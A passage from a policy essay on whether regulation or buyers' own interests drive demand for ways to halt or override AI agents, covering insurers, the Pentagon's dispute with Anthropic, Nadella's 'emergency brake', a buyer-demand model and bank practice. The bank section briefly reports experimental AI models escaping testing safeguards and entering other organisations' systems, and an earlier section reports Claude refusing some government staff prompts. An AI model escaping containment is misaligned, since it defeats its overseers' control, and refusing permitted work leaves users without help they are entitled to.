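Liability can also make control slightly less attractive. A company that receives a warning and doesn't use a working stop button looks worse in court than one that had no practical way to intervene, and it may find it harder to blame the seller. This added liability probably matters less than the losses a stop control prevents, but a cautious lawyer could advise a client to leave more of the control and responsibility with the seller.

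### Insurers and private certificates

Insurance could ease some of this worry, but insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

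When an insurer excludes all AI losses, buyers have more to fear from AI but get no reward for controlling it. A company that can halt its agent in one second loses the same cover as one that can't halt it at all.

Insurers can also set specific conditions for cover, as they do in cyber insurance. Cyber insurers began asking companies whether staff had to use a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, when logging in. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, alleging that the company had misstated its use of this protection. The two sides soon agreed to rescind the policy. Insurers could ask about stop controls in the same way, and a buyer that answered falsely could lose its cover. So far there is little public evidence that insurers turn away companies that lack such controls.

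The closest private equivalent may be AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025 alongside its insurance business. Its controls include restricting an agent's unsafe actions and letting people intervene in real time. Auditors check the agent's supplier, so a buyer can ask for the certificate instead of writing its own test.

A better-known certificate, under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI in general. The organisation may omit controls on the standard's list if it justifies doing so. The certificate therefore does not prove that anyone can halt a particular agent.

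Requirements like these may not reflect buyers' own preferences. A company that installs a stop control to satisfy its insurer might remove it if the insurer stopped requiring it, just as it might if a regulator repealed a rule. But the insurer asks for the control because it would have to pay for the loss, not because a law tells it to ask. It makes sense to treat insurers, and large customers that demand certificates, as a third source of demand, alongside rules and buyers' own preferences. These sources can overlap. For example, if an insurer copied its questions from Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the demand would come from a rule.

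Large companies that cover their own losses could help show whether buyers want these controls themselves or because insurers require them. If those companies buy the same controls without an insurer asking, the insurer's condition mostly adds paperwork to something buyers already want.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, took unusual steps in 2026 to get the control it wanted over an AI product. In July 2025 it had signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

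That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses.

No outside rule required the Defense Department to ask for an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. OMB's memo doesn't apply to national security systems or address sellers' usage limits. The negotiators were following an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who in January 2026 told his officials to put the term in every contract for AI services. But Hegseth heads the department that was buying the AI, so the order was the buyer's own preference made into a rule.

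The department's main reason was that a company should not decide what the military may do. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its worries were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold "veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. An officer in the middle of an operation would not want to make that call. Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company did not object.

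The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either of the two forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, as the radio station WFMD reported. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that "operational control" belonged to the president and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the department's position, stressed that operational uncertainty arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

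Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would give people little protection. The company also said that giving up these limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

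On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

### What kind of control the Pentagon wanted

The department already had most of the powers over Claude that matter to the claims agency. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. It also could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means to enforce the usage limits. The department's first justification relied on a fear that Anthropic might disable or change the model during a war, but the district court noted that the government later backed away from this.

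A seller can also limit a model before delivering it, by training it to refuse certain requests. The federal appeals court in Washington gave this much more weight in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), where the majority wrote that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. One such case seems to have been at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial model refused some of the staff's prompts. According to the district court, Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and there was no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the result.

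The two courts' accounts are more compatible than their conclusions. Anthropic may have had no way to switch Claude off, while the department still couldn't be sure that Claude would do everything it was told. That uncertainty is a real loss of control for a buyer. The department worried that the model might stop when it was needed, which is different from the claims agency's problem of an agent that keeps acting after it should stop.

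Removing the seller's limits doesn't make a system easier to halt. It can reduce human control, since one of the limits in dispute barred the use of Claude in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. So a buyer that fights for control may want something different from what OMB and the EU require. GSA's first draft of its AI clause asked for both a means of intervention and a right to any lawful use, but only the first would help anyone stop an agent.

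The department gave up a product that Hegseth himself said had "exquisite capabilities", which suggests that it cared a great deal. But its actions are hard to interpret. The district court agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but found that the wider punishment was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Some of what the department did may therefore have had more to do with anger than with operations. Its demand for the contract term is better evidence of what it wanted, since it made that demand months before the public quarrel.

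The order to stop also showed how quickly agencies can discontinue a product. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and OPM blocked access to Claude, on the day of the president's announcement. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. The military gave its offices 180 days. Replacing a model inside other companies' defence software takes much longer than switching off a chatbot that staff open in a browser.

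The courts have not settled the dispute. On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel exclusion under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

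### Nadella's emergency brake

In an essay on X in October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should assume that any advanced model they use could be compromised. He wanted an authorised person at every company to be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*).

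Nadella's reasons don't depend on regulation. Nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to its training data or internal settings the way engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. Nadella wrote that a seller's assurances don't relieve the buyer of responsibility for the results.

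Nadella would treat models like employees with powerful access, who may be honest and still make mistakes or fall victim to an attacker. Companies already give such employees an identity, limit their privileges and log what they do. For AI, he wants those controls to sit outside the model, which would have protected PocketOS. He repeated the argument in November at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney (Neely, 2026, *Treat your AI models as insider risk*).

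Microsoft stands to gain if customers follow Nadella's advice, because they would need more of the software it sells for managing identities, permissions and logs. It also runs Foundry, a marketplace where customers can choose among models from different developers, and one of Nadella's principles is that no important outcome should depend on a single model. When he criticised Anthropic's safeguards earlier in the year, EMARKETER's *Microsoft CEO’s Claude Fable critique exposes the risks of AI model lock-in* observed that his critique conveniently steered users to Foundry. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) complained that his advice leaves buyers with the cost and the liability, and doubted that Microsoft would build the means of stopping AI.

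The essay is mainly evidence of what one seller thinks buyers should want. His argument could still be right, and a seller that warns customers against trusting models too much is taking some risk with its own products. Microsoft could show that buyers do want control by publishing how many of its customers have set up a way to stop an agent mid-task and how often they test it.

Nadella has also urged companies to make sure they can replace their main model. His warning came days after the US government made Anthropic withdraw its then flagship models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from customers around the world, according to The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms*. Companies that relied on either model now had a practical reason to be able to work without it. A more everyday reason, according to EMARKETER, is that models' prices and performance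 keep changing and a buyer that can switch has more bargaining power.

This is probably the most common commercial reason buyers want control, because it applies even when the AI works perfectly. But it only explains why they want the power to discontinue use, not the power to halt the AI.

### The missing survey

Surveys could help separate these motives, but no independent survey seems to have asked buyers whether they would still want override and halt controls if no rule required them. Asking managers whether human oversight matters to them is not much use, because nearly everyone will say yes, whether they are thinking of a regulator, a lawsuit or their own database.

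A better survey would offer buyers the same agent with and without a stop control, at different prices, and compare companies that face a rule with similar companies that don't. It would ask separately about overriding, halting and replacing the product, since a buyer might pay well for one and nothing for the others. Companies that sell oversight tools have the most reason to pay for such research, but they also profit if it finds strong demand, so a survey from them would be much weaker evidence.

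## Is regulation the main source of the demand?

The demand for controllable AI probably did not begin with regulation. When bankers explain why they adopt AI safely, they mention rules slightly less often than their own risks. Regulation could still account for much of the demand, because a buyer that already has good reasons to want a stop control may not pay for one until a rule gives it another. Nobody has measured how often that happens.

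### Three meanings of "main source"

"Main source" could mean whoever asked for control first. The first to ask for control over AI in the US government were mostly people outside it. Friedler and Selbst begin their history in 2014, when a coalition of civil rights groups published principles for "big data". In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in the errors of a tool that scores defendants before trial. IBM, Google and Microsoft published principles in 2017 and 2018, and by 2019 researchers could compare 84 such documents. OMB imposed its duties years later. But the civil rights groups spoke for the people AI would be used to judge and were not buying it themselves. Those people have more to lose from a bad decision than the buyer does.

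The "main source" could also mean the reason buyers give most often. Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals about what most drives safe AI adoption at their institutions. Risk mitigation came first with 36.5%, ahead of regulatory compliance with 30%. The company sells compliance products to banks, so it had no obvious reason to understate the role of regulation. But the question was about AI safety in general, so the answers may not hold for stop controls, and banks are more heavily regulated than most buyers.

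The third meaning is how much of the demand would disappear without the rules. A government needs to know this before it repeals a rule or writes a new one, but it is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe the same buyer both with and without the rule. Buyers' stated reasons are a poor guide. A buyer may cite the regulator out of habit but want the control anyway, or talk sincerely about risk but drop the request once its lawyers stop insisting.

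### The argument in four premises

In this third sense, regulation is the main source of the demand only if four things are true:

1. The rules require a power to override or halt AI.
2. The rules bind buyers.
3. Buyers pass the requirement on to sellers.
4. Without the rules, buyers would ask for materially less.

The rules differ a lot in what they require. Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the EU's trading standards clearly call for a way to stop the system. OMB's memo asks only for "intervention", without specifying what kind, and the US bank guidance leaves out AI agents. A duty to discontinue use also makes buyers want control, but the control they want is the ability to remove the software. For US agencies and banks, the argument therefore supports this narrower claim, not the claim that rules make buyers demand the power to override and halt AI.

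Rules also bind buyers less tightly than their wording suggests. Some agencies did retire systems around OMB's deadline, and the SEC has repeatedly fined brokers under the market access rule, but buyers can often avoid a rule by deciding that it doesn't cover their system. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reports that under the 2011 bank guidance, most banks classified Microsoft's Copilot as a productivity tool, not a model, and gave it to staff without validating it. Agencies did much the same when they decided that AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. *Banks are scaling AI. They aren't governing it fast enough* (2026), from the consultancy Grant Thornton, reports that in a survey of 950 business executives, banks were more likely than any other industry to say their AI controls were untested.

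Soft rules can still bind through the people who apply them. The American Banker opinion piece on questions left open by the new bank guidance notes that GAO judged the 2011 guidance to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules. It predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they monitor their agents, regardless of what the new guidance leaves out. Regulation may even have shaped the bankers' answers to Grant Thornton, since people used to examiners know what a tested control looks like and may be quicker to admit they don't have one.

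The evidence is thinnest on whether buyers pass the requirement on to sellers. Abhishek Sharma, the founder of Move78 International, argues in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that many sellers outside the EU will first encounter the Act in a customer's questionnaire rather than through a regulator. That is plausible, but a seller can answer with documents and leave its product unchanged. None of the agencies in FedScoop's account mentioned asking a seller for a new control.

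Buyers can also build the control themselves by limiting what the agent can reach on their networks. This is still demand for control, though a count of tenders would not include it. In Europe, whether buyers pass their requirements on to sellers will matter less once the AI Act's duties apply, because sellers will have to build in a stop control either way.

The remaining question is what buyers would ask for without the rules. The best support for the fourth premise is the history of "naked" access to US stock exchanges, where competition led some brokers to omit cheap checks until the SEC required them. On the other side, Sheeran (2026) argues in *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act* that practice in these industries is outpacing the law. Microsoft's Nadella also wants companies to have an emergency brake for reasons unrelated to regulation.

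Neither Sheeran's argument nor Nadella's helps much in estimating how many buyers would pay for a control they were free to leave out. Sheeran's is weak evidence about demand without rules, because a bank that is ahead of the AI Act still answers to bank supervisors. Nadella's describes what buyers should want.

### A model with 100 buyers

A simple model helps show what that number depends on. Suppose a stop control costs *c* a year. It is worth *v* a year to a buyer for its own reasons, such as avoiding losses. If the buyer goes without it, there is a chance *p* each year that someone enforces the rule, which would cost the buyer *F* in fines, repairs and lost business. The buyer demands the control when

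*v* + *p* × *F* > *c*

Let the control cost $20,000 and enforcement cost $200,000. Now take two invented markets of 100 buyers each. In both, 30 buyers value the control at more than its price, but the other 70 are spread differently:

| Private value of the control | Buyers in the close market | Buyers in the distant market |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 30 | 30 |
| $18,000 | 50 | 5 |
| $12,000 | 10 | 15 |
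| $4,000 | 10 | 50 |

Without a rule, 30 buyers in each market want the control. With one, the result depends on how likely enforcement is:

| Yearly chance of enforcement | Expected cost of going without | Close market: buyers who want the control | Distant market: buyers who want the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 30 | 30 |
| 2% | $4,000 | 80 | 35 |
| 5% | $10,000 | 90 | 50 |
| 10% | $20,000 | 100 | 100 |

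The rule has the same wording and penalty in both markets, but at a 2% chance of enforcement it adds 50 buyers in the close market and only five in the distant one. Repealing it would remove more than 60% of the demand in the close market, compared with one-seventh in the distant one.

Wolters Kluwer's survey can't establish whether regulation is the main source of demand, because regulation can produce most of the demand even when no buyer names it as the main driver. In the model's close market at 2%, the typical buyer gets $18,000 of value from the control itself and $4,000 from avoiding enforcement. If asked for the main driver, that buyer would truthfully name its own risks, and so would all 80 buyers who want the control. But 50 of those 80 would give it up if the rule went away.

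Real buyers are probably at different distances from the threshold. A bank whose agent can send money to the wrong people has a lot to lose itself, so a light rule may be enough to persuade it. The claims agency is further away, because a wrongful suspension mostly hurts the claimant. Only a serious chance of enforcement would change the agency's mind, and OMB's memo states no penalty.

US lenders seem less worried about enforcement than they were. After a significant drop in regulatory penalties, Wolters Kluwer (2025) reported that an index of lenders' concern about managing risk and compliance had fallen from 117 in 2023 to 99 in 2024 and 88 in 2025. The index is not about AI, but if bankers expect fewer penalties in general, they probably expect fewer for a missing stop control too. Under the model, those near the threshold would then stop asking for one.

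The model leaves out the effect a rule can have on what buyers privately want. Buyers may learn from the rule about a risk they had overlooked, or come to believe that a completed form is enough to ensure safety. The calculation also has to be done separately for each power, because a buyer may value being able to replace a product far more than being able to stop it.

### What buyers did after the EU's delay

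The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk duties until December 2027 looks at first like a natural experiment on whether those duties drive most of the demand. If they do, buyers should have asked for fewer stop controls once the deadline moved.

Banks in the EU welcomed the delay, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). This suggests that the duties would have made them do work by August 2026 that they weren't otherwise going to do. It doesn't show that the unwanted work was a stop control, because a bank could be happy to give its loan officers an override screen and still dread the documentation.

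Abhishek Sharma expected buyers to carry on despite the delay. He wrote after the EU's institutions had reached a political agreement on it in May but before it became law, and argued that "procurement has its own clock". Contract renewals and supplier reviews fall due whether or not the law is delayed. There seem to be no published figures to check his forecast against. No seller appears to have announced that it was postponing a stop control, but sellers would be unlikely to publicise that.

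Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because the delay only postpones the duties. A bank that signs a three-year contract in late 2026 will still be using the product when they start, so it has reason to ask for an override screen now. We would therefore learn little about what buyers want for themselves if demand held up, though we would learn more if it fell sharply.

Products that reach the market before the cut-off may provide a clearer test, because they stay exempt until their design changes significantly. If private lenders buy an exempt product and still insist on an override screen, the AI Act is a less likely explanation, although banking rules or insurers could still be the reason.

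Researchers could start by counting how many public tenders for high-risk uses in the EU's central database, Tenders Electronic Daily, mention a way to override or stop the system. They could also compare work on chatbot notices and override screens inside the same company. PEX Network's *EU AI Act 2026* explains that the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot kept its original date of August 2026. If companies finished the notices on time but put the override screens on hold, the deadlines were probably driving both.

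In a 2025 PEX Network survey of 220 professionals who work on business transformation, 43% had an AI governance policy and 29% had none. These figures are a rough baseline. Repeating the question would show whether companies lost interest after the delay, though a company can have a policy without being able to stop an agent.

### What US banks did once the guidance excluded agents

The US bank regulators' decision in April 2026 to leave generative and agentic AI out of their model guidance is a second test, with some evidence of what followed. By November, several large and mid-sized banks were tightening control over their own agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). Reuters' sources attributed this to incidents at technology companies. Experimental OpenAI models had escaped their testing safeguards and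 got into systems at several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Several banks then set up internal teams to examine their own systems.

The banks are separating agents from critical systems and restricting the agents' credentials. According to one source, they are also limiting how long an agent can keep working, keeping passwords and records out of its reach, and preparing backup plans in case they have to shut it down. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* (2026) also lists kill switches.

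Most of these measures limit what an agent can do before anything goes wrong, as a narrower access token would have done at PocketOS. The time limit works like a fail-safe, and the backup plans make it easier to discontinue use. Reuters mentions banks improving their ability to stop harmful activity, but doesn't mention them asking sellers for a stop control.

This counts against the strongest version of the claim, that banks would stop caring about control once the guidance stopped covering agents. But it falls well short of showing that they would want the same control without any regulation, because supervisors were still active. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that US and European regulators were scrutinising banks' agents, and the OCC published its framework for examiners less than three weeks before the Reuters report. Banks faced both the incidents and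 the scrutiny within the same few months, and in the model a frightening accident and a higher chance of inspection have the same effect. If the incidents had made the control worth $10,000 more to every buyer in the distant market, demand would have risen from 30 buyers to 50, as it does with a 5% chance of enforcement.

The April change was also smaller than it looks. Most banks had already avoided validating generative AI by saying it was not a model, so the exclusion freed them from guidance they were hardly applying to it. Whichever theory is right, their behaviour probably changed little.

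Shortly before the incidents, many bankers did not feel ready to stop their AI. In Wolters Kluwer's survey, published in May, 34% said their institution was least prepared for kill-switch protocols, and 38% said it was least prepared to report an AI failure to regulators. The figure in the title of Crosman's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) is the sum of these two groups, not the share of banks without a kill switch. A bank that is least prepared for reporting could also lack a kill switch, and the survey does not show how many such banks do.

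Some observers want banks to act without waiting for a rule. An article in the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights argues that a bank must decide before an incident who may shut off an AI model, because the model can repeat a fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices the pattern. The article also says a rulebook is unlikely soon. Evidence is missing on how many banks could halt an agent in March 2026 and how many can now.

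### Rules that codify existing practice

Regulators often write rules that require what careful companies already do. Counting every compliant buyer then overstates the rule's effect, because some of them had the control before the rule existed.

According to Risk.net, supervisors let banks' practices mature and then codified them in the 2011 bank guidance. It thinks the same could happen with generative AI, because at least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, were validating these systems by default, including Copilot, while most of their competitors were not. In March 2026, Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk executive at Citi, proposed that banks formally treat each generative AI system, and each application built on it, as a model to validate before use. He would add other controls, above all a human in the loop. The head of AI at a large global bank, by contrast, told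 Risk.net that "you cannot validate a foundation model."

These banks all faced the same guidance and made opposite decisions, so their own judgement clearly matters. But the stricter banks' practice is hard to separate from regulation. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were already validating generative AI while the old guidance was in force. Citi's Sharma expects regulators to publish separate guidance for generative AI eventually, and a bank that shares his view may build its controls now to avoid rebuilding them later.

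A rule copied from existing practice can still create most of the demand. In the model's close market, a regulator could copy its rule from the 30 buyers who already have a stop control, and the rule could lead 50 more to get one. Then 50 of the 80 buyers with the control would have it because of the rule.

### Features built for Europe and sold everywhere

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread worldwide through markets. A company that sells in the EU has to meet EU standards. If making a separate version for other countries costs more than it saves, the company sells the European version everywhere. Bradford thinks this happens when the market is large, the regulator is capable, the rules are strict, the regulated activity can't easily move elsewhere, and the company can't easily divide its production by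 region.

Apple's products show how much the last condition matters. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple put USB-C on iPhones sold around the world. When another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, it opened iPhones to them in the EU in 2024 but not in the United States. A company can easily vary its software by region when it has something to gain.

A stop control is probably more like the charging port. Once a seller has built one, the seller gains little by removing it for American customers, some of whom will like it. The records and instructions the AI Act requires are easier to limit to European customers. Researchers disagree about how far the effect will reach. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively predicted in 2022 that the effect would be likely for high-risk systems sold by large US technology companies. Alex Engler, then at Brookings,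 expected a more limited effect, because many high-risk systems are built for one customer or one country and sellers can adapt them locally.

It is too early to say who is right, since the duties do not apply yet. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied already had a documented way to pause or stop them. Some sellers may have been preparing for the AI Act, but others probably built the control because agents are annoying to use when nobody can interrupt them.

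If the effect does occur, it will be harder to tell how much of the demand comes from regulation. Suppose sales required by European rules cover the engineering costs, and the price of a stop control falls from $20,000 to $10,000. Without any rule of their own, 90 buyers in the close market and 50 in the distant one would now want it. They would appear to be acting on their own preferences, and in a sense they would be, but without the European rule they would face the old price. The change could also outlast the rule, because if the EU repealed Article 14 after sellers had built their stop controls, many sellers would have no reason to remove them.

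Buyers no longer have to ask for the control when it comes free with the product. An American company could end up with a stop control because of a European law, without wanting one or training anybody to use it.

### Rules that also speed up adoption

Some of the documents that require control also encourage organisations to use more AI. OMB's 2025 memo aims to accelerate federal use, and OPM reinterpreted the high-impact test so that agencies would use AI more in hiring. The OCC says in a footnote to its framework for examiners that it supports "the reasonable adoption" of AI, in line with the president's executive order. According to American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, the 2011 guidance was designed to reduce the risk of using bad models, while its replacement also recognises the risk of not using models. Its example is a bank that can't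 use AI to defend itself against attackers who already have it.

Clear rules can have this effect even when they aren't meant to promote anything. In a separate survey of 148 financial institutions, Wolters Kluwer (2026) identified regulatory clarity as one of two critical conditions for adopting AI successfully. *AI Is Nearly Universal in FinServ; Confidence Is Not* (Corporate Compliance Insights, 2026) reported that a majority of the institutions said guidance from regulators would help their efforts most. A bank may welcome a rule about stop controls mainly because complying with it allows the bank to buy the agent.

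More adoption increases demand for control, even if no buyer's preferences change. Suppose a government campaign doubles the distant market to 200 buyers with the same mix of values. At a 2% chance of enforcement, the number who want a stop control rises from 35 to 70, and the number without one rises from 65 to 130. A seller that saw its orders double might wrongly conclude that customers had become more careful.

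Real adoption may also be running ahead of control. Close to three-quarters of companies plan to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% have a mature way of governing them, according to Deloitte figures quoted by American Banker. About 32% of the 148 institutions Wolters Kluwer surveyed had AI or machine learning in production, but only 12% described their strategy as well defined and resourced. Accidents can slow adoption, and one of Reuters' sources said the Hugging Face incident had a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest models.

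The claims agency might buy its payments agent because the White House wants agencies to use more AI, and ask for a stop control because OMB requires oversight. In that case, government policy leads to both the request and the risk that makes it necessary. If the government repealed only the oversight rule, the agency would still have the agent but would have less reason to pay for a way to stop it.
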